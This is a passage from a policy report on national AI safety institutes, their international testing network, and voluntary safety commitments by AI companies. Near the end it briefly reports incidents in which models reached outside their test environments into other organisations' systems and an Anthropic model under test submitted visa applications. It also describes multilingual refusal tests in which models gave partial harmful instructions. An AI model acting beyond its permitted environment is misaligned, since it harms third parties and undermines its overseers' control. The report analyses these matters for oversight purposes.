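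The centre later stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By August 2026, more than a year after the first renaming, members of Congress were asking why. It has since changed its name again, to suit President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics fear officials there could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

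Both could turn out to be right. The White House has shown that it can get a developer to restrict a model, which the centre never had the power to do. Test results that reach the right official may therefore have more effect now. But Romania's first anticorruption office left ministers alone while one of them controlled its budget and appointments. The centre was still not publishing its research in November 2026, so if the White House came to favour a faster release, nobody outside the centre would have findings to cite, and no law would protect its staff.

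## Later AI safety institutes and their international network

After Britain and the United States, about ten governments founded or promised AI safety institutes. The best public record of what these later institutes can do comes from three joint tests they ran through an international network launched in November 2024.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to support AI safety institutes and links between them. Japan had already set one up in February. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, quote the statement's description of what such institutes do: "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". A government could therefore keep its promise by publishing guidance and never testing a model. Linos and Pegram found that safeguards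 worded this flexibly in the Paris Principles spread no further than safeguards left out of them. On that evidence, the Seoul statement would not have led many governments to start testing.

Nobody could force governments to found an institute. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, attributes the spread of institutes partly to competition, since each government wanted to shape international AI policy to its own liking. Britain also offered an example to imitate. Some developers told the think tank that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first.

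The American government launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. The United States chaired the network, and the other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, were not founding members, while Kenya joined without having signed. Kenya's delegate was its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

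Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated fakes, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute. USAID, the American aid agency, was to provide $3.8 million of this for work in its partner countries, but the Trump administration dismantled the agency the following year. Members have since helped each other mostly with tools and expertise. Britain gives away its testing software, and Singapore ran many of the joint tests on its own platform.

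Several of the new bodies appeared around international meetings. Canada launched its institute eight days before the San Francisco meeting, and South Korea opened one a week after it. India and France announced theirs at the end of January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris AI summit, and a Chinese association introduced itself at the summit. The timing could reflect governments that wanted to be seen to have an institute, or sincere officials who used a summit as a deadline to get a decision from a busy minister.

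### What the later bodies have

In the table below, the budgets for Singapore, Canada and the EU AI Office come from the Centre for Future Generations. The last column draws on *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which uses the published reports to work out what each member did in the three joint tests. A dash marks a gap in the sources; the body may still have staff, money or access to models.

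| Body | Founded | Known staff and money | Legal powers over developers | Special access to models | Joint tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | – | None | Cooperation agreement with Anthropic (2025) | 1 |
| Singapore | 2024, from a centre founded in 2022 | S$50 million start-up grant (2022) | None | – | 3 |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | €46.5 million to start; over 125 staff (2025) | Enforces the AI Act | Can demand it | 1 |
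| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | None | – | 0 |
| South Korea | November 2024 | – | None, but the 2025 AI law gives it a legal basis | – | 1 |
| France | January 2025 | – | None | – | 1 |
| India | Announced January 2025 | – | None | – | Not a member |
| China's association | February 2025 | – | None | – | Not a member |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | About A$30 million | None | – | 2 |
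| Germany | Decided June 2026 | – | None planned | – | Not a member |
| Kenya | Proposed in 2026 | Four credited authors in each 2025 test | – | – | 0 |

The Canadian institute's budget is about C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's. The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies that is also a regulator, and the Centre for Future Generations doubted that the office could do both jobs well. More than 104 days after its launch, the office still had no head for its AI safety unit. In less time, the British institute had published a progress report and hired well-known researchers.

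China's AI Safety and Development Association brings together existing universities and research institutes and represents them in talks abroad. India likewise spread its institute's work over several universities. Such a body is easy to announce, but its members may already do serious research, so its lack of a building is weak evidence about its abilities.

Australia belonged to a network of AI safety institutes for a year before it announced one. During that year, it ran its own tests in two joint exercises. It therefore had some of the function of an institute before it had the form, which is the reverse of isomorphic mimicry.

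### What the joint tests found

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot test published at the San Francisco launch. They tested the general knowledge of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, as well as its command of different languages and how often it made things up when answering from a given text. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The testers also found that small differences in method could change the results, which matters if two institutes want to compare their findings.

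In February 2025, members examined whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. Singapore led the test, with Japan as co-leader. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, and Singapore ran them on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Another AI model scored the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the scores. On the Kiswahili prompts, results for the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. Sometimes a model warned that a request was harmful but still gave part of the instructions.

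The automated scorer disagreed with the human checkers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 15% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. If a model gave harmful answers to 30 of 600 prompts in one language (5%), a scorer that got 15% of all the answers wrong would make 90 mistakes. Its results might look precise, but they would be almost useless for judging how safe the model is in that language.

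The third test, published in July 2025, covered agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led the part on hacking. Automated scorers did worse here, disagreeing with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. They were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The published accounts differ somewhat on who did what. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan among the leaders of the agent test, while Adan and colleagues found only that Japan had translated, checked and analysed results. They acknowledge that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members', so a member with no recorded tests may still have run some.

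With that caution, all ten members except Kenya and Canada ran models in at least one test. Canada translated prompts into Cantonese and Farsi and analysed the answers, much as Kenya did for Kiswahili. Canada is rich and has many AI researchers, so poverty can't be the only reason a member leaves running models to others.

Members designed these exercises to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a particular product was safe. The exercises also exposed weaknesses that a developer could fix, such as the half-refusals in Kiswahili. To find out whether anyone fixed them, members would have to repeat the test on newer versions of the same models. Adan and colleagues found no further joint test of any kind by October 2026.

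### Does Kenya have an institute?

The network has listed Kenya as a member since it began. Adan and colleagues refer to "Kenya's AI Safety Institute" and say it has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they name no law, budget or office for it.

The Kenyan government's draft AI policy of July 2026 says that a Kenya AI Safety Institute "will also be created", The Star (2026) reported. Before a high-risk system came into wide use, the institute would examine whether it was secure, unbiased and in line with ethical standards. It would also track AI incidents, according to Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback*. The committee that drafted the policy had aimed to finish by June 2026, iAfrica reported, but the policy was still a draft in September.

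So Kenya probably had no operating institute in September 2026. It had a seat in the network, a government envoy to fill it, and a small group of people who did the technical work. The cabinet needed only one meeting, on 30 June 2026, to set up a standing committee of ministers on AI, according to *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

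Kenya did contribute technical work, however. In the multilingual test, the Kenyans checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the agent test, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which they considered important risks in their region. France was the only other member outside the leading group to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues found no sign that the Kenyans could have rerun the tests themselves.

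A government with no AI safety institute joined the international network of institutes, and its researchers used the membership to test for a kind of fraud that others might have overlooked. They did so even though joining without an institute looks like a promise made for appearances. Similarly, members of Suharto's human rights commission in Indonesia took up a role that he may not have meant seriously.

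### Germany founds an institute before deciding what it is

On 8 June 2026, two years after Germany made its promise in Seoul, the country's National Security Council decided to create an AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). Germany also had a practical reason to act, beyond any wish to conform as a late adopter. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that the idea gained attention during a public debate about whether hackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against German banks.

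For now, the institute is "virtual". Two existing agencies supply its core. The Federal Office for Information Security covers security, and the Federal Network Agency covers safety. In early August, a ministry spokesperson said this core was already at work and in touch with its British and French counterparts and the EU AI Office. The government formally announced the institute on 31 August.

Germany has not settled how much the institute should cover. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cyberattacks. The later announcement added AI's opportunities and promised a wider remit in a second phase. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants the institute to study only how the most advanced models threaten national security and technological independence. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to examine privacy, ethics, and the use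 of AI in jobs, health care and policing too. That would probably take many more people with quite different training.

A German institute that wants to test frontier models has to hire people whom developers would pay far more than the civil service does. Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of making the institute a GmbH, a limited company owned by the federal government. A company can hire and spend more flexibly than a government agency, but German budget rules normally stop bodies that depend on federal grants from paying more than the government pays its own staff. Parliament or the finance ministry might therefore have to grant an exemption for higher salaries, whichever legal form the government picks.

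Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host the institute. Wählisch considers the location much less important than what happens after the researchers find a serious danger. Nobody has decided which authority could then demand that a developer fix the problem, or when the public would hear about it. He warns that without a procedure for acting on such findings, the institute could do impressive research that changes nothing, a form of means-ends decoupling.

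Interest groups have asked for the institute to be clearly separate from regulators so that developers will trust it. The two agencies that now make up the institute are both regulators, though the information security office says the institute itself will not regulate. Developers may find this easier to believe once the institute has its own staff.

In late 2026, Germany had founded its institute but hardly equipped it. After six months, that is no evidence that the institute exists only on paper. A better early test is whether the government does the work that doesn't depend on unsettled questions. For example, it could ask developers for access to their models before it chooses the institute's city or salary scale.

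### Singapore had the laboratory first

Singapore's AI safety institute had money and researchers before it had the title. The country founded its Digital Trust Centre in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and made it the national AI safety institute in 2024. By the time of the Centre for Future Generations' survey, Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model, which means it had deliberately tried to make the model misbehave.

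Singapore's institute is also the only later institute that led all three joint tests and ran models in each. For the multilingual test, it wrote the guide for the human checkers and the software that calculated the results. In July 2026, it published *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, on a problem that the network had discussed the previous December. People usually use a model through an application, such as a bank's chatbot or a hospital's booking assistant, which adds its own instructions, data and tools, so the same model may be safe in one application and unsafe in another. The paper advises evaluators to identify the risks of the whole application, imitate the conditions in which people will use it, and judge both its results and how it reached them.

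This record shows that Singapore equipped its institute and that other governments used its work, but not that developers changed anything. It is also weak evidence of what another country would gain by copying the institute, because Singapore had the capacity before it had the institute. Many countries copied Singapore's anticorruption agency without the courts and officials that made it effective.

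### A new name and a narrower subject

In December 2025, members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development as the reasons. The UK became the network's coordinator.

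Neither reason explains why the word "safety" was dropped. A more likely explanation is that the United States, which hosted the meeting, had removed the word from its own institute's name six months earlier, and Britain had done so before that. A neutral name made it easier for the United States to stay. But Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea still use "safety" in their institutes' names, and Germany chose it for a new institute in 2026.

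Britain's institute continued much the same research after it was renamed, but the network's output has changed more. The network was founded to build a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations", and in 2025 its members tested whether models would give harmful answers, leak data or help with fraud. Their first joint product under the network's new name, NAAIMES, was *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for independent evaluators who test models for businesses and governments, and it mainly covers how to measure what models can do.

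In the guide, the network tells evaluators to decide exactly what they want to measure before choosing a test. They should avoid tests on which every leading model already scores near the top, and tests whose questions a model may have seen in training. They should score all models by the same rules, but need not always give them the same prompts. If a model solves 40% of problems with a standard prompt and 70% with a prompt that suits it, the first figure is right for comparing how models respond to the standard prompt, and the second is closer to what the model can do. Evaluators should also compare automated scores with human judgement on a sample of answers, which the multilingual test had shown to be necessary.

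The guide does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, how likely a model is to behave in a particular way, or how to interpret results. Evaluators need most of these to judge whether a model is dangerous. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them, and that it plans to work on agents next. The narrow subject may be a sensible first step rather than a retreat. If the network has still published nothing on safeguards after a few more guides, the name will seem to reflect a smaller ambition.

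The guide is voluntary and only a few months old. It would be evidence of use if testing firms cited it in their reports or governments required it when they buy tests.

### Did the United States leave?

Rost wrote in April 2026 that the United States had withdrawn from joint testing and that the network's coordinating function was "increasingly nominal". The network still listed the United States as a member in July.

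The record supports the claim about testing. The United States helped lead the pilot in November 2024, under President Biden. In the February 2025 test, a month after President Trump took office, its only recorded contribution was comments on the hacking results. It took no part in the agent test in July 2025. The network has published no joint test since then, so it is unknown whether the United States would have joined another.

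The United States did not leave the network, however. The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) said in February that the centre would continue to promote American interests in the network's discussions. The guide of July 2026 draws more on earlier American guidance than on any other document. The United States seems to have stopped running tests with its partners but kept a strong influence over the methods they recommend.

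"Increasingly nominal" is therefore too strong for the network's work on methods, which produced its first joint guide three months after Rost's paper. The phrase fits joint testing rather well, since the network held three tests in its first nine months or so and published none in the following year. The network also could not protect its members' access to models. In September 2026, the White House asked two American developers not to give new models to the British institute, which then coordinated the network.

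### Copies for standing or a division of labour

A skeptic might say that most of the later institutes are copies that governments created for international standing. The Seoul promise was easy to keep, several bodies appeared shortly before a summit, and Kenya joined the network without having an institute.

A more favorable view is that small institutes don't need to test frontier models. Only a few companies build them, and those companies would lose time and risk leaks if a dozen governments each wanted early access. If the British institute finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, users in Canada benefit too. Canada can then spend its smaller budget on other work, such as safety in languages that British testers don't speak. France's institute recommends in a paper that evaluators with limited resources first ask which decision a test would inform and what result would change it. For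 many governments, that decision is whether a ministry should buy a particular system, and they can make it without seeing an unreleased model.

The joint tests support this view. Members contributed languages and local knowledge that the leaders lacked, and the scoring errors in Kiswahili, Telugu and Japanese show why that knowledge matters. Canada's institute has no recorded runs of its own, but that alone does not make it a façade.

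But members should choose their division of labour, and Adan and colleagues doubt that they always did. The members who knew a language best often had no control over the tools used to score tests in it. Kenya could add fraud tasks to the agent test but could not decide what counted as a failure. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of a test, and keep the right to publish and reuse what it helped to build. They admit that they can't tell from documents whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

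If the institutes are specialising, each should return to the same subject year after year, and others should use its results. Singapore comes closest to this so far. One would also expect someone to run Kenya's fraud tasks on newer models, and developers to ask for the Kiswahili findings. If governments mainly wanted standing, their institutes should be busiest around summits and have little to do once the network stops organising tests.

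Specialisation also makes the smaller institutes depend on the few that test unreleased models. The British institute reports its findings to developers in private, so it is unclear how much the other members learn from its tests, even when its access to models is secure. The EU AI Office could reduce this dependence because it is the only member with a legal right to demand access to a model. The others would benefit only if it could share what it found.

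## Safety commitments signed by AI companies

Governments have also asked AI companies to sign safety promises. Sixteen companies did so at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and six signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. A company can keep such a promise without legislation or public funding, so a rich developer that breaks one can hardly blame a lack of resources. But it has competitors, and holding back a profitable model could cost it a lot of money.

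### How offices and procedures come to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do to comply. Employers, with help from lawyers and personnel managers, opened equal-opportunity offices, wrote policies and set up grievance procedures. In 1992, she argued that these structures signalled obedience to the law while leaving managers largely free to hire and promote as before.

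Courts gradually accepted the structures as evidence of compliance. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it had a reasonable complaint procedure and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use it. Edelman and her colleagues later found that federal judges had become more likely to defer to such structures, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law regulates end up shaping what it means.

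In Meyer and Rowan's account, an organisation keeps inspectors away from the gap between its structure and its work. Edelman goes further and argues that inspectors may look closely and still find nothing wrong, because they have adopted the organisation's own structure as their standard. A complaint procedure can help the people who use it, so a judge who gives it some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake. The danger of accepting structure as the standard is greatest when a law is vague and its results are hard to measure, as is true of most rules on AI safety.

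### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and over 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

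*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. Its codes required members to work on reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

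The researchers followed about 1,500 companies with 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production. For example, a plant that released 130 weighted units when similar plants usually released 100 was dirtier than its peers, even if a larger plant released 500.

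On average, companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than those that did not, and they polluted more for their type of production. Edelman had likewise found that visible organisations were the most likely to adopt grievance procedures. In the simpler statistical models, members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That last estimate depends on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160, so it rests on little data.

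The study is good evidence that members did not improve faster than other companies, but weak evidence that membership made them worse. Members may have appeared to pollute more at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before while members continued at their old pace, perhaps because critics turned their attention to companies outside the programme. Members' emissions still fell a lot, so anyone who looked only at those might have credited Responsible Care with the fall.

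King and Lenox contrast the programme with one in the American nuclear power industry, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing accident risk. That industry's association inspected its members and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can find out what a company does and have no stake in protecting it. Two industries are too few to establish this, and AI only partly resembles each of them. Like nuclear power, it has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely.

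In 2002, a chemical industry representative said the industry had replaced its programme's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

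### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company would assess the risks of its models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it planned to stay below them. If it could not reduce the risk enough, it would not develop or release the model.

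The promise not to release is firm, but much of the text is more flexible. Companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing risks, so a company could comply by saying that none were. Linos and Pegram's work on human rights commissions suggests that governments ignore such flexible wording, and companies have no obvious reason to treat it differently.

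Twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit, although xAI's was only a draft. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories still had no published framework in November 2025, including IBM, Samsung, Mistral AI and all three Chinese signatories. Samsung and IBM could have afforded to write one. If a signatory published nothing because it had no frontier model, it is unclear why it signed.

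That twelve companies published frameworks is some evidence that the summit had an effect. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post written at the time, listed only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as having risk thresholds of any kind when they signed. If that quick survey was right, the other nine introduced their frameworks between signing and March 2025, ten months later. Some might have written one anyway as their models improved, but the rush to publish before the Paris summit suggests that the deadline at least affected the timing.

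### Weak frameworks and undisclosed conduct

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 54%.

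The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which one of the reviewers helped design. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that aviation had decades to develop its safety practices, and a perfect score may be unrealistic for companies that started in 2023. The 54% is a fairer comparison because at least one developer had already accepted each of its parts. Among the decision-making criteria, the companies did best on procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%.

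The companies did much worse on risk thresholds, which were central to the Seoul promise. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Frameworks used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity, so people could reasonably disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

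Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, have committed to outside reviews of their compliance. Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it followed its procedures, so a reviewer could find full compliance even if the procedures failed to reduce the danger.

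The best evidence on whether companies keep such commitments comes from a study of earlier promises that 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%.

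Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may protect its weights well but not disclose how, because the details could help attackers. Some signatories mostly did not build models and had few weights to protect. The low score is therefore better evidence of secrecy than of carelessness. It is still relevant to the Seoul commitments, whose signatories reaffirmed much the same practices, including protecting weights.

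Early signatories scored higher than late ones, which resembles the pattern Westphal and Zajac found with executive pay plans. This may also be a selection effect, because the first companies to sign were mostly large developers with safety teams, which would probably have scored well without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report six months after signing on what they have done differently, which would help separate the effect of signing from what they would have done anyway.

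### One promise, followed to the release of a model

The promise to set thresholds had its clearest effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's framework required stronger protections for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or similar weapons. In May 2025, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached that level, so it released the model with better security for its weights and with filters to block help with such weapons. The framework did not require these protections for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day.

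A written threshold changed how Anthropic released a specific model. The change required extra computing power and led to some harmless questions being blocked by mistake. But Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so little of this change can be attributed to the summit. Anthropic also released the model when it was ready to, and no developer is publicly known to have cancelled a release because of a framework. About a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights against some of its own more sophisticated insiders. Whatever the reason for that revision, it made the standard easier to meet.

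A company can claim to follow its framework while giving outsiders little to check, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. OpenAI released the model a week before the Seoul announcement and said its risk was medium or lower under the framework. OpenAI had also promised in the framework to publish a scorecard, but according to the forum post on the Seoul commitments, it had not done so. It published a detailed account of the tests in August, three months after people began using the model.

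Companies have been slower to keep promises about outside testing. In November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had reportedly not done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute later reached access agreements with the major developers, which fits the view that practice catches up with promises late, although the White House interrupted that access in 2026.

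Companies have weakened other promises since making them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry lower its standards. This could happen because each company could truthfully say that it had added little to the risk its rivals had already created.

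Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. It argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer if others continued. That may be a reasonable prediction about its competitors, but a joint promise like the one in Seoul should have solved this problem, since all the signatories had agreed to stop in such a case. Anthropic, whose framework was the highest rated, evidently did not trust the others to do so.

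The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic explained its decision. Stelling and colleagues found other changes that had no clear justification, so outsiders could not tell whether they were sensible updates or retreats.

### From promise to legal duty

The European Union and California have turned parts of these promises into law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks. They can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and covers models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework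 can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

These laws add legal consequences for failing to publish a safety framework or breaking one. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that published nothing risked only bad press. In California, a large developer that publishes no framework breaks the law, and the state can take legal action against a developer that doesn't follow the framework it published.

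But Edelman's argument suggests a way around such a law. A developer in California writes the framework by which the state will judge it, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. For example, a promise to "consider" stopping training is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to stop at a measurable threshold. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation, and many frameworks already contained such flexible wording before the California law took effect. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, but it gave competition as its reason, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law played a part. The European code is less open to this problem because it sets criteria for a framework's content.

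There is not yet good evidence that developers behave differently where they face a penalty. Neither authority is known to have fined a developer for breaking its own safety framework, and the European Commission has only been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Most leading developers are also subject to both laws, so there is no obvious group of similar companies without penalties to compare them with. A company may also give the EU AI Office a good framework without publishing it, and outsiders would then wrongly count the company as having none.

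Comparing promises that the laws cover with promises they do not could show whether penalties matter. If penalties matter, the same company should keep the covered promises more reliably. For example, it might publish its framework on time in California but remain vague about whether outside evaluators can publish their findings. Frimpong would expect such laws to add visible structures more than control.

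### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached outside their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring worked, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

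The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping to self-regulation. Amazon and Microsoft had signed the Seoul commitments but are not among the accord's six signatories.

The accord would still require real changes at most of the six companies if they had done only what their 2025 frameworks described. The table gives Stelling and colleagues' scores for the three parts of a framework that are closest to the accord's checks. A dash means no score is available.

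| Company | Internal audit | Outside audit or review | Board committee on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Nvidia | 0% | – | 10% or less |

OpenAI could probably meet the accord's promise about its board with a committee it already had, so its compliance would be poor evidence that the accord had changed anything. A new board committee at Meta or Nvidia would be much better evidence. All six companies had little or nothing in writing about internal audit. Some may have had internal audit teams that their frameworks didn't mention, and all six may have added such teams since 2025.

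The accord itself had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance by the same date. Because of the words "will aim to", a company that misses the board review can say that it tried, but one that hires no auditor by the end of December will clearly have missed a deadline.

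None of these dates had passed by early December 2026, so nobody could yet say whether the companies had complied. Once the December and January deadlines pass, outsiders will be able to answer the first of the four questions, whether the companies founded the teams and auditing arrangements, and perhaps whether they equipped them, but not whether anyone used them. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have not agreed to a date by which the auditors must finish. The auditors will report to the company's board, and the accord does not require anyone to publish what they find.

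The accord still improves on Responsible Care in one respect, since it provides for outside auditors from the start. Whether they are the informed outsiders King and Lenox had in mind depends on what the companies let them see and what happens when they find a problem. Auditors have a reason to avoid offending a company that chooses and pays them. Before the companies signed this accord, Rost compared six AI governance arrangements and rated voluntary commitments by frontier developers as the weakest design.

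The task force may supply some of the missing pressure. Its first action came in October, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The administration had already used an export control order against Anthropic that summer, so companies had reason to take the warning seriously. But they can't easily tell which failures would be penalized or how heavily. By contrast, the nuclear industry's regulator had published rules and its own inspectors, and it could close a plant without the president's involvement.
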